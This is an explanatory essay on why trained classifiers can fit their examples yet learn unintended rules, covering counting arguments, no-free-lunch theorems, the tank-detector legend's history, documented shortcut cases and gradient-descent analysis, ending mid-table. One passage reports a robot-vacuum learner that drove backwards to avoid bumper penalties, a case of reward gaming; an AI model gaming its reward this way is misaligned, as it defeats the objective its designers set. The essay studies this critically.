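# Why a trained classifier can fit its examples and still miss the concept its designers meant

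## The problem: many rules fit the same labelled examples

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, people collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the right answer. A program then searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. When the labels are categories, the rule is called a classifier. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines classifiers as functions that split a set into two classes, such as rainy days and sunny days.

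A classifier can label every training example correctly and still follow a different rule from the one its designers intended. In a well-known story, possibly a legend, a neural network meant to detect tanks had learned to detect cloudy weather. Bad data or sloppy programming can cause this, but it can also happen without them, because many rules fit any finite set of examples, and the examples alone do not determine which one the program learns.

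### How training works

The tank detector's input is a photograph, represented as a long list of pixel brightnesses. The model is a formula that turns this list into a number between 0 and 1, which the designers read as the probability that the photograph shows a tank. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, from a few hundred in a small neural network to many billions in a large one. Each setting of the weights gives one rule for sorting photographs, and the set of all such rules is the model's hypothesis space.

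Training needs a measure of how badly the current rule does, called the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for each training example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confident mistake that leaves only 0.01 for the correct label gives 4.6. The training loss is the average over all the training examples, and it cannot fall below zero.

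Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step, starting from random weights. At each step the computer works out how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Most practitioners use a small random sample of the examples at each step, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The search is local because each step depends only on the loss near the current weights, and the computer never surveys the whole hypothesis space. The procedure works only with pixels and labels, and nothing in it refers to tanks.

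Before training, the designers usually set aside a random part of their labelled examples. After training, they test the classifier on this held-out set to check that it has done more than store the training photographs.

The designers want the classifier to work on inputs well beyond either set. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the goal of supervised learning as estimating the entire function behind a fixed data set. The function the designers want is the *intended concept*, the rule the classifier should follow on every input it may receive, including inputs unlike the training examples. For the army, that rule is "this photograph shows a tank", in any weather. The *training distribution* is the process that produced the training examples, including any coincidences, such as which camera the photographer used and on which afternoons. A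 *distribution shift* is a difference between that process and the one that produces later inputs. For example, there is a shift if the photographer worked in October and the army uses the detector in July.

### Eight inputs, 256 rules

If each photograph is reduced to three yes/no features (whether there is a tank, whether the sky is cloudy, and whether a road is in view), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, do the same arithmetic with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not.

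Suppose the photographer took every picture with a tank on an overcast day and every picture without a tank in sunshine. Tanks and clouds then always coincide, so only four of the eight inputs appear in training.

| Tank | Cloud | Road | Training label | Rule "tank" | Rule "cloud" | Rule "tank or cloud" | Rule "tank and cloud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
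| no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | never seen | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | never seen | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | never seen | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | never seen | no | yes | yes | no |

All four rules in the table get every training label right. So do twelve others, because a rule that fits the training labels can give either answer on each of the four unseen inputs, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules in total. Some of the twelve are odd, such as "go by the tank if a road is in view, and otherwise go by the cloud". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit, and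 on any unseen input they divide equally among the k labels. Here, eight of the sixteen rules give "yes" for a tank in sunshine and eight give "no".

Of the sixteen rules, one matches the intended concept on all four unseen inputs, four match it on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. The rule that matches on none is "cloud", although it labels all of the photographer's examples correctly.

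More photographs from the same process don't eliminate any rules. Ten thousand more pictures of tanks under cloud and empty fields in sunshine would only repeat the same four inputs, leaving sixteen rules. One picture of a tank in sunshine, with no road, reduces the number to eight and eliminates "cloud" and "tank and cloud". One picture of an empty field under cloud, also with no road, reduces it to four and eliminates "tank or cloud". The intended concept is one of the remaining four, and the other three misclassify only pictures with a road.

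The tank is the *core feature*, a property of the input that defines the intended concept. The cloud is a *spurious feature*, which merely accompanied the tank in the training data. Pictures in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a tank in sunshine, are *minority examples*. The two pictures could distinguish the tank rule from the cloud rule, when ten thousand others could not, because they were minority examples.

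### The count for real images

In *Magical Categories*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky considers images 256 pixels on a side in which each pixel is either black or white. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with more than nineteen thousand digits. A concept divides these images into positive and negative ones, and the number of ways to do that is 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. To identify one concept by elimination, a learner would need a label for every possible image, which would leave no new images to generalise to.

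Yudkowsky's figure measures how little the labels exclude for a learner that could adopt any rule at all. Nearly all of the concepts it counts can be described only by listing images one at a time, and a real network could compute only a tiny fraction of them. A network with a billion 16-bit weights, for example, has at most 2 to the power 16 billion settings, far fewer than the total number of concepts. The figure therefore doesn't count the rules that a given network might adopt, and it isn't the probability of adopting a wrong one. If fifteen out of sixteen fitting rules are unintended, training may produce an unintended rule more or less often than fifteen times out of sixteen.

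Something other than the labels must therefore largely determine which rule the classifier learns. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

### Why every learner needs a bias

*Inductive bias*, a neutral term, is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training examples equally well. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without any such preference can't generalise beyond the examples it has seen, and the eight-input case shows why. If the program keeps all sixteen fitting rules and takes a majority vote on the tank in sunshine, the result is an eight-to-eight tie. If it picks one of the sixteen at random instead, each answer is equally likely.

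Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem extends this to every learning procedure. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target concepts on which one does better as there are on which the other does better, if one counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training set. In yes/no problems without noise, every target concept has a twin that agrees with it on every training input and reverses it on every other input. An algorithm receives identical training data in the two cases, so it must return the same classifier. If that classifier makes mistakes on 10% of the unseen inputs under the original target, it makes mistakes on 90% of them under the twin, an average of one half. Since every target has a twin, the average error on unseen inputs over all targets is also one half, for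 every algorithm. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states that, on average over all possible distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on points it has not seen.

Cross-validation is the standard practice of comparing several learning algorithms on held-out data and keeping the best. A counterintuitive corollary of Wolpert's theorem is that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, does just as well when averaged over all targets.

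Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many readers have drawn the wrong moral from the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert's early gloss was that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this depends on treating every possible labelling of the world as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the outset that learning is impossible. In the later paper, Wolpert calls that assumption a mathematical tool and denies ever recommending it, but adds that rejecting it doesn't help much. An algorithm does well to the extent that its preferences match the problems it meets, and knowing that the real world is not uniform is not enough to identify those preferences. Both sides agree that any procedure for getting from data to a rule needs some preference from outside the data, and this applies to the tank detector too.

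Past experience can supply only part of the preference, according to Ebtekar and colleagues, because learning which preferences tend to work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. In their toy version of evolution, creatures survive each day only if they answer that day's question correctly. If the first creatures' rules are a uniform sample of all possible rules, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

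In 1989 *Limitations on Inductive Learning* reported tests of three learning algorithms on concepts defined over three yes/no features, which is the same scale as the eight-input case. One of the algorithms was a neural network with back-propagation, the standard way of computing the gradient. All three did very poorly over the full range of concepts because their biases didn't suit most of them.

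Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman, who defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that these observations equally confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two hypotheses imply different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

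The natural response to grue, and to the odder of the sixteen rules, is to prefer the simplest rule that fits. This is a real constraint and probably a good one, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. In terms of the three features, "tank" and "cloud" are equally simple, since each uses one feature. In terms of pixels, "cloud" may only require adding up the picture's brightness and comparing the total with a threshold, while "tank" requires recognising a vehicle from any angle, even half hidden by branches. So a preference for simplicity that rules out grue might well favour "cloud" over "tank". Finding out which of the fitting rules gradient descent reaches takes theorems and experiments, since it can't be settled by counting the rules.

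### What a held-out test guarantees

Classifiers routinely pass held-out tests. This is evidence that they have a bias suited to the data, because a rule picked at random from all those that fit the training examples would almost certainly fail. Passing also provides a surprisingly general mathematical guarantee.

Suppose the designers held back 100 photographs and the classifier gets all 100 right. Let ε be its true error rate, meaning the chance of a mistake on a fresh photograph from the same process. The chance of getting all 100 right is then (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰. This is just under 5% when ε is 3%, and lower when ε is higher, so the designers can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3%. Langford states the general result that, after zero mistakes on m fresh examples, the true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ. For m = 100 and δ = 0.05, this bound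 is about 3%. It holds for any classifier and any distribution, provided the designers choose the classifier without knowledge of the test examples.

Langford states that the result rests on one assumption nobody can verify, that the examples come independently from a single distribution. The tank detector's held-out photographs come from the same pile as its training photographs, so they too show tanks under cloud and empty fields in sunshine. A classifier that computes "cloud" scores 100 out of 100 on them, and its true error rate on that distribution is zero. If tanks and clouds each appear in half of the pictures, independently of each other, the same classifier is right half the time. The guarantee is correct for the original distribution, but it is no use to the army because it doesn't cover pictures like these.

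If no set of photographs is more than two percentage points likelier under the new process than under the old one, the classifier's error rate can rise by at most two points. Yudkowsky's claim that even a slight difference in context between the training problems and the real ones leaves "no statistical guarantee" that past success will continue is therefore a bit too strong mathematically. But designers seldom know how large the shift will be, and the change from tanks always under cloud to tanks in any weather is a large one.

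Even without any distribution shift, a classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare kind of input. Suppose one photograph in a hundred is a minority example, either a tank in sunshine or an empty field under cloud. The rule "cloud" is wrong on every minority example, but its true error rate is only 1%. It makes no mistakes on a test of 100 photographs about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

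### Shortcuts, overfitting and wrong labels

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy data set that illustrates this problem. Each image contains either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The team trained a small, fully connected network with three layers to tell stars from moons. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the objects were elsewhere. The network had learned to classify the images by the object's position instead of its shape.

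At least three rules separate these training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. In terms of pixels, the location rule is about as simple as a rule can be. It adds up the white in two quarters of the image and subtracts the white in the other two. But people go for shape without thinking about it, and the location rule looks contrived to them because it groups opposite corners together.

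Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some of all possible rules classify the training examples correctly. Only some of those also work on a held-out set from the same distribution, and only some of those keep working when the distribution changes but the intended concept stays the same. The next table adds the tank detector to their example.

| Kind of rule | Stars and moons | Tank detector | Where it first fails |
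|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | "star" whenever any pixel is white | "tank" whenever a road is in view | on the training examples |
| Overfitting solution | recall each training image individually | "photo 1 yes, photo 2 no", and so on | on held-out examples |
| Shortcut | location, or number of white pixels | "cloud" | on examples from a changed distribution |
| Intended solution | shape | "tank" | nowhere, if training succeeded |

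A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training distribution, including held-out examples from it, but fails when a coincidence in the data no longer holds. An overfitted classifier, by contrast, relies on details of individual training examples that don't recur, so an ordinary held-out test reveals the problem. That test doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the coincidence recurs in the held-out set. More data from the same source is a good way to reduce overfitting, but it doesn't help when the coincidence has no exceptions, as the ten thousand extra tank pictures illustrate.

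Wrong labels are a different problem. Suppose the people who labelled the photographs had tagged army trucks as tanks. The intended concept would then not fit the training examples, so any classifier that fitted them perfectly would have the wrong rule. A held-out set with the same labelling mistakes would not reveal this. In the shortcut case, every label is correct and the intended concept fits as well as any rule could, so checking the labels more carefully would not help. At the extreme, labels may correspond to no concept at all. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which several popular image networks reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, after the experimenters had replaced all the labels with random ones. Those networks had memorised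 their training set, and nobody would expect them to generalise.

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the distribution shifts, a feature whose connection with the label isn't causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can overturn. Their own definition compares features by how a model treats pairs of inputs that agree in one feature and differ in the other. From it they prove that, if a core feature exists, any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature, which seems to make the term cover nearly every error. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a feature is spurious if it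 carries information about the label in training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. The cloud in the eight-input case would not qualify, because the tank already determines the label and the cloud adds no information. The definition by distribution shift, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also adopts in substance, covers the tank case and is the one that matters for the evidence on it.

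Even that definition depends on someone deciding which rule was the right one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the researchers had wanted a detector of object positions, classifying by shape would have been the shortcut.

Inductive bias makes a network favour one rule over another. Geirhos and colleagues list its components as the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. (Ebtekar and colleagues reserve the term for assumptions external to the data, which excludes the training data.) The star-and-moon case shows the influence of architecture. A convolutional network trained on the same images and labels could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image.

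### A shortcut can have the lowest possible loss

A classifier can learn a shortcut even if its training never gets stuck. Gradient descent is a local search, so it can get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small step raises the loss although a much lower loss exists elsewhere. But in the eight-input case, all sixteen fitting rules make zero errors on the training examples. Similarly, a network that computes "cloud" can assign the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to 1 on every training photograph, which brings its training loss as close to zero as that of a network that computes "tank". Even a perfect optimiser that examined every possible setting of the weights could not use the training loss to rule out "cloud".

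Liu and colleagues showed that networks with the same perfect training accuracy can compute very different rules, and that the starting point of a local search can decide which rule is learned. They trained the same architecture, an 18-layer network called ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 in two ways. Some runs started from random weights, as usual. The others started from weights that had already fitted random labels on altered copies of the same photographs, and then trained on the correct labels. Both kinds of run reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but on the test images the first kind averaged 84.8% and the second 56.0%. The team had deliberately chosen the second starting point to harm the result, and the gap nearly disappeared (94.7% and 94.2%) when they added two common aids to training, altered copies of the images with their correct labels and a penalty on large weights. Because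 the gap appeared on ordinary held-out images, this is a case of overfitting rather than of a shortcut.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) describe a shortcut as a solution whose loss is about the same as the intended solution's on the training distribution but far higher on the shifted distribution. They illustrate this with two curves, 1.5x⁵ + 2x and 1.5x⁴ + 2x, which are never more than about 0.12 apart for x between 0 and 1 but reach 52 and 28 at x = 2. They trained a small network on 1,000 points from the first curve between 0 and 1, with a little noise added, and then measured which curve its predictions followed between 1 and 2.

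By default the network followed neither curve. Its typical error was 18.1 against the first and 8.8 against the second. The team then gave the network one extra input. When this was x⁵, the predictions stayed within about 0.24 of the first curve. When it was x⁴, they stayed within about 0.26 of the second curve and missed the first by about 9, even though the first curve had produced all the labels. Between 0 and 1, all these networks fitted about equally well. Because x⁴ and x⁵ can be computed from x, the extra input gave the network no new information about the labels.

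## The tank story and better-documented cases like it

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) tells the tank story while arguing against a proposal to have an AI learn its values from examples of human happiness. In this version, the US Army wants a neural network that can detect camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train a network on half of each set until it labels them all correctly. It also labels the 100 held-back photographs correctly. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have had to guess, and the odds against 100 correct guesses in a row are about 10³⁰ to 1. But when the Pentagon runs its own tests, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the plain forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days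 from sunny ones.

A network that followed the "cloud" rule would produce exactly these results if tanks and weather were unrelated in the Pentagon's photographs, but it is unclear whether anyone ever built such a network. Yudkowsky had met the story in several versions without finding an original source, and calls it a parable that "might or might not be fact". Fraser (1998) had told it ten years earlier with the same numbers, setting it in the 1980s, and thought that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter". Perhaps it doesn't matter when the story is only used to explain the idea, but an invented case is not evidence of what trained networks do.

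### The search for a source

The writer Gwern Branwen looked for the source of the tank story on and off for years, and published about two dozen versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Almost every detail varies. In one version the network has to separate American tanks from Russian ones, and in another, real tanks from plywood cutouts. It relies instead on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or the blurriness of spy photographs. Someone notices the mistake within hours, during a demonstration for the military, or in the 1991 Gulf War, when robot tanks start "firing like crazy" on hazy days. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

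The versions of the tank story describe different kinds of failure. Branwen points out that in some, the network fails on held-out photographs, which would be overfitting. In others, it fails only on photographs from a new source, which would mean it had learned a shortcut.

When a version of the tank story cites a source, the chain of citations is short and often ends at *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), a critique of neural networks by two brothers at Berkeley. It calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. Kaufman, who investigated the story's origin in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Hubert Dreyfus also published nearly the same passage in a 1992 book but left out the word "legend", so the book's readers had no reason to doubt the story.

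The oldest trace of the tank story is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles on training a random net to detect tanks in a picture. At the end he stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks came from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had perhaps only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His email doesn't mention anyone testing this idea. Branwen takes that omission as a sign that nobody ever confirmed the suspicion, since Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would probably have heard.

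Branwen suggests that the work behind the talk was a 1962–63 project at the company Philco-Ford, which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in a 1964 paper. Their system looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, and that the promised funding then went to a different group. That would explain why nobody published anything to contradict a rumour.

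This system probably could not have relied on brightness. A 1962 report from the same project describes preparing the images with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point with its surroundings. In its simplest form, it replaces a pixel's brightness with four times that brightness minus the sum of its four neighbours'. If the whole picture becomes brighter by the same amount, the additions cancel and the result doesn't change. Shadows would still show up after this step because they have edges, and in the version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus the network does detect shadows. But the Philco-Ford photographs seem to have had similar lighting throughout. The designers also calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of adjusting them step by step, so if this was the network in the legend, it wasn't trained by local search.

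In Branwen's reconstruction, people who heard Fredkin's question retold it until they were describing the possible flaw as a real one. Later tellers added details, such as how the army found out, and Dreyfus's published version then set the story's form. This is plausible, but the link to Kanal and Randall is a guess, since Fredkin doesn't name the speaker in his email and other groups were doing similar work.

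One of those groups, whose name the censors removed, wrote *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), now in the CIA's declassified files. The group's engineers trained an adaptive recogniser to separate tanks from background. On images it had not seen, the recogniser got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, or 84.3% overall. If the overall figure is weighted by the number of samples, about five in six of the test samples were tanks, so labelling every sample a tank would have scored about 83%. The perfect scores in the legend would have been remarkable for the period.

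Branwen concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told" and that the event probably never happened. Kaufman also thought someone had likely made it up, partly because it lets the listener feel superior to the experts and partly because no participant had come forward to correct it. Secrecy could explain why none had, but after fifty years one would expect some report to have surfaced, so "probably never happened" seems about right. The AI Incident Database still lists the story as incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and Branwen's essay is one of the three reports on file for it.

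### What Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded

The tank story is a legend, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus use it to make a good argument. They start from the requirement that an intelligent network generalise, which means giving the same output for new inputs of the same type. The designer has one definition of that type in mind and may call an unexpected answer a failure to generalise. But one could "equally well" say that the network has been using a different definition all along and that the new input only revealed the difference.

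This holds whether or not the army's network existed, and Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about the intended solution.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also draw a much stronger conclusion, that a network must have the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even its socialisation to share people's sense of how to generalise. The tank story doesn't support this. One picture of a tank in sunshine would have excluded the "cloud" rule without making the network any more like a brain. They could fairly answer that somebody has to know which picture to add, and that other coincidences would remain. Choosing data is difficult for those reasons, but that leaves open how closely a network must resemble a human brain.

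Dreyfus and Dreyfus also anticipated Liu and colleagues' finding that networks can agree on every training case and still differ on new inputs. They suspected that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publishing the one that did best on additional test cases.

In Fraser's version of the story, someone works out what went wrong by looking at the photographs, without examining the network. Fraser still took the story to show that nobody can work out what a network with more than a few dozen neurons is doing.

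### Cases with a named witness

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told two stories of this kind on camera in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. In the first, a friend in Italy trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, with visual input to distinguish the scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that, in one of the bottom corners, one set had single whole notes where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

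Minsky spotted the cue himself, which makes this better evidence than the tank story. But he was speaking from memory, he doesn't name the friend, and going through the data could only show that the corner separated the two sets. To learn whether the perceptron used the corner, the friend would have had to cover it or swap the notes, then run the machine again. Minsky mentions no such test. His second story is a version of the tank story in which two rolls of film came out of the developer looking different. He places it at "one of our research institutions" and gives no names.

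Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described making the mistake in his own laboratory, in an account that Branwen quotes. His team was building a classifier for 54 classes of insects. The specimens were stored in boxes sorted by class, so the student workers who photographed them went through one class at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, which formed bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well. Then the team made a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's answer, and found that the classifier was relying on the bubbles instead of the insects.

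This is the best of the anecdotes because Dietterich was there, he explains how the coincidence got into the data, and the evidence came from the classifier as well as from the photographs. He gives no accuracy figures, and a saliency map is an imperfect guide to what a network computes, but there is no good reason to doubt the main point. He advises randomising "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with insects of many classes, and the training set would have contained plenty of minority examples even if nobody had thought about bubbles.

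In 2017 Gidi Shperber described a more recent case, an entry in a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to classify fish in photographs taken on boats. Shperber started from VGG, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The adapted network seemed to solve the problem almost immediately, then failed on the validation images for submissions. One could predict the kind of fish from the boat. Unlike the bubbles, this problem was discovered by testing on other images, much as in the tank legend.

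Another popular example, a network that told wolves from dogs by checking for snow in the background, was flawed by design, though Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described it in 2017 as a mistake that a network had made. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier to see whether people would detect the flaw. They reported the experiment in the 2016 paper that presented LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input led to a classification. After looking at LIME's explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow as the cue, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can expose a shortcut, but it isn't a case of a shortcut catching researchers by surprise.

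### Would a modern network learn the weather?

Branwen also thinks the tank failure is considerably less likely with a convolutional network of 2017 than it was in the 1960s. Most of Branwen's reasons are sound for a rule based on average brightness, but they are weaker for the cases involving bubbles and boats.

Engineers commonly standardise pixel values before training, which can remove differences in brightness between photographs. Suppose a sunny photograph has an average brightness of 180 and a cloudy one an average of 90. If the program subtracts each picture's own average, both end up with an average of zero. If it subtracts the average of the whole collection, say 135, they end up at +45 and −45, and the network can still tell them apart. Even the first method leaves the shape of a cloud or a shadow intact.

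Engineers also use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. These may be randomly cropped, flipped, recoloured, brightened or darkened. A network that relied on brightness would then make mistakes during training, and the loss would push it towards other features. This works for the properties that the alterations change. A flipped and darkened photograph of a fishing boat still shows the same boat, and engineers wouldn't think to replace the boat unless they already suspected that the network was relying on it.

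The architecture of convolutional networks also makes them less likely to learn a rule based on overall brightness, because they rely more on edges and small patterns than on averages across the whole image. But they can still learn misleading cues that have edges, such as bubbles and boats. This reason also doesn't necessarily apply to newer image models with other architectures.

Branwen puts more weight on the size and variety of modern training sets. When a network has to separate 1,000 categories in a million photographs from many people, places and cameras, it is hard to find one shortcut that works for many of the categories. But a shortcut for a single category is enough to get that category wrong. AI Weirdness' *when data is messy* describes an image network at the University of Tübingen that had "tench", a kind of fish, among its categories. When the researchers had it highlight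 the pixels that mattered most for that category, it highlighted human fingers against a green background. Most of its training pictures of tench showed people holding up the fish as a trophy.

Small projects with a few hundred pictures usually start from a network already trained on a large collection. Branwen thinks such a network has learned so much about edges and shapes that it would have difficulty discarding that knowledge and going by brightness alone. That may well be true of brightness, but in the fishing contest Shperber started from an ImageNet network and it still failed. Knowing many shapes presumably helps a network recognise boats as well as fish.

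The last group of reasons concerns detection. Developers can inspect the patterns that a network's early layers respond to, or make a heatmap of the regions that influence its output. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe, citing Yudkowsky's tank story as motivation, tried this on a picture of a tank with VGG-16, a version of the network from the fishing contest. Covering the tank's treads affected the classification, but covering the sky had little effect. Developers can also have a network mark the tank's location in the picture, and a network that only measured brightness could only guess.

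Such checks don't prevent a network from learning a shortcut, but they can stop people from relying on it, as Dietterich's saliency map did. Somebody has to run the check and recognise that the result is wrong, which is easy when the highlighted pixels are bubbles and harder when the cue is on or beside the object. A network that identified a tench by the hands around it would still locate the fish fairly well.

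Together, these reasons support Branwen's claim that a network trained and checked in the normal way is very unlikely to be deployed as a brightness detector. Branwen accepts that other failures from biased data surely happen "at least occasionally", but doubts that they are common or serious. If they were, people should be able to list many deployed systems that biased data had made useless, and wouldn't need to cite a fictional story from fifty years ago. Branwen also notes that classifiers usually lose some accuracy on a different data set without failing completely.

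### Bad data and wrong objectives

Branwen would rather people worried about objectives. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward its designers define. One hobbyist connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever the bumper sensors registered a hit. It learned to drive backwards, because the back had no bumpers.

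More data would not have helped here, because the program had found a good way to earn the reward as written. A better learning algorithm would only have found it faster. Biased data, by contrast, tends to be a self-limiting problem, according to Branwen, because a system in continuous use makes mistakes that become new training examples and correct it. In the tank story, the army's network would soon have been given photos of tanks in sunshine, and its errors on them could have been used to retrain it.

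The contrast is useful, but a classifier's mistakes lead to its correction only if somebody notices them, labels them correctly and retrains the system, and only if the harm from the first mistakes is tolerable. If an insect classifier had been used only on Dietterich's original photographs, no counterexample would have appeared. The two problems also overlap when designers train a network on examples to supply the reward, because a shortcut learned by that network gives the wrong objective to any system trained on its reward.

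These anecdotes can't show whether shortcuts are common or rare. Dietterich's insect case shows that a competent team can train a classifier that does well for the wrong reason. Ten more cases like it would not give a rate, because nobody counted the classifiers that learned what their designers intended or the shortcuts that went undiscovered. People pass on the cases that are funny and complete. Branwen's inference from the shortage of public disasters has the same problem, because a team that finds a shortcut like the bubbles in time has little reason to announce it, and a shortcut that lowers a system's accuracy by a few points doesn't make much of a story. Estimating a rate requires studying networks that weren't chosen because they had failed.

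## Theorems on which rule gradient descent reaches

When several rules fit the examples, we can calculate which one gradient descent reaches if the model is simple enough. Our first example is a tank detector with two inputs and two weights.

### Two features and two weights

Each photograph's label is +1 if it shows a tank and −1 if it doesn't, and the core feature has the same value as the label. The spurious feature is +3 under cloud and −3 in sunshine, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. It is larger because the weather changes nearly every pixel, whereas a tank covers only some. The detector multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the two results to get a score, and answers "tank" if the score is positive. The intended rule needs only a positive weight on the core feature and zero weight on the spurious feature. It gets every training label right, while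 a rule that answers "tank" whenever it is cloudy gets 95% right.

The margin is the score times the label, and it is positive when the answer is right. With two classes, an example with margin m has a cross-entropy loss of ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In a gradient step, each example changes each weight in proportion to the label times the feature times the probability that the detector currently gives to the wrong label. An example that the detector already gets confidently right therefore barely changes the weights.

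When both weights are zero, every wrong label has a probability of one half, so all the examples contribute equally to the gradient. The average of label times feature is 1 for the core feature and 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 for the spurious one, so the first step moves the weights in the ratio 1 to 2.7. A majority example then has a margin proportional to 1 + 3 × 2.7 = 9.1, and a minority example has a margin proportional to 1 − 3 × 2.7 = −7.1. After one step, whatever the learning rate, the detector computes "cloud", getting every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

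Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a similar result for an approximation of very wide networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Let βₛ be the strength of the spurious feature, β꜀ the strength of the core feature, and α the share of majority examples. If βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, then for an initial period the expected margin is positive on every majority example and negative on every minority example. With βₛ = 3, β꜀ = 1 and α = 0.95, the condition holds because 2.7 > 1. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not define "strength" strictly. In the two-weight detector, a feature's size counts twice, once in the gradient and again in the score, so the comparison is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 against 1. After the first step, the detector would misclassify minority examples even if the weather agreed with the label in only 56% of the photographs.

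Later steps undo part of the damage. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights develop roughly as follows.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 0.49 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

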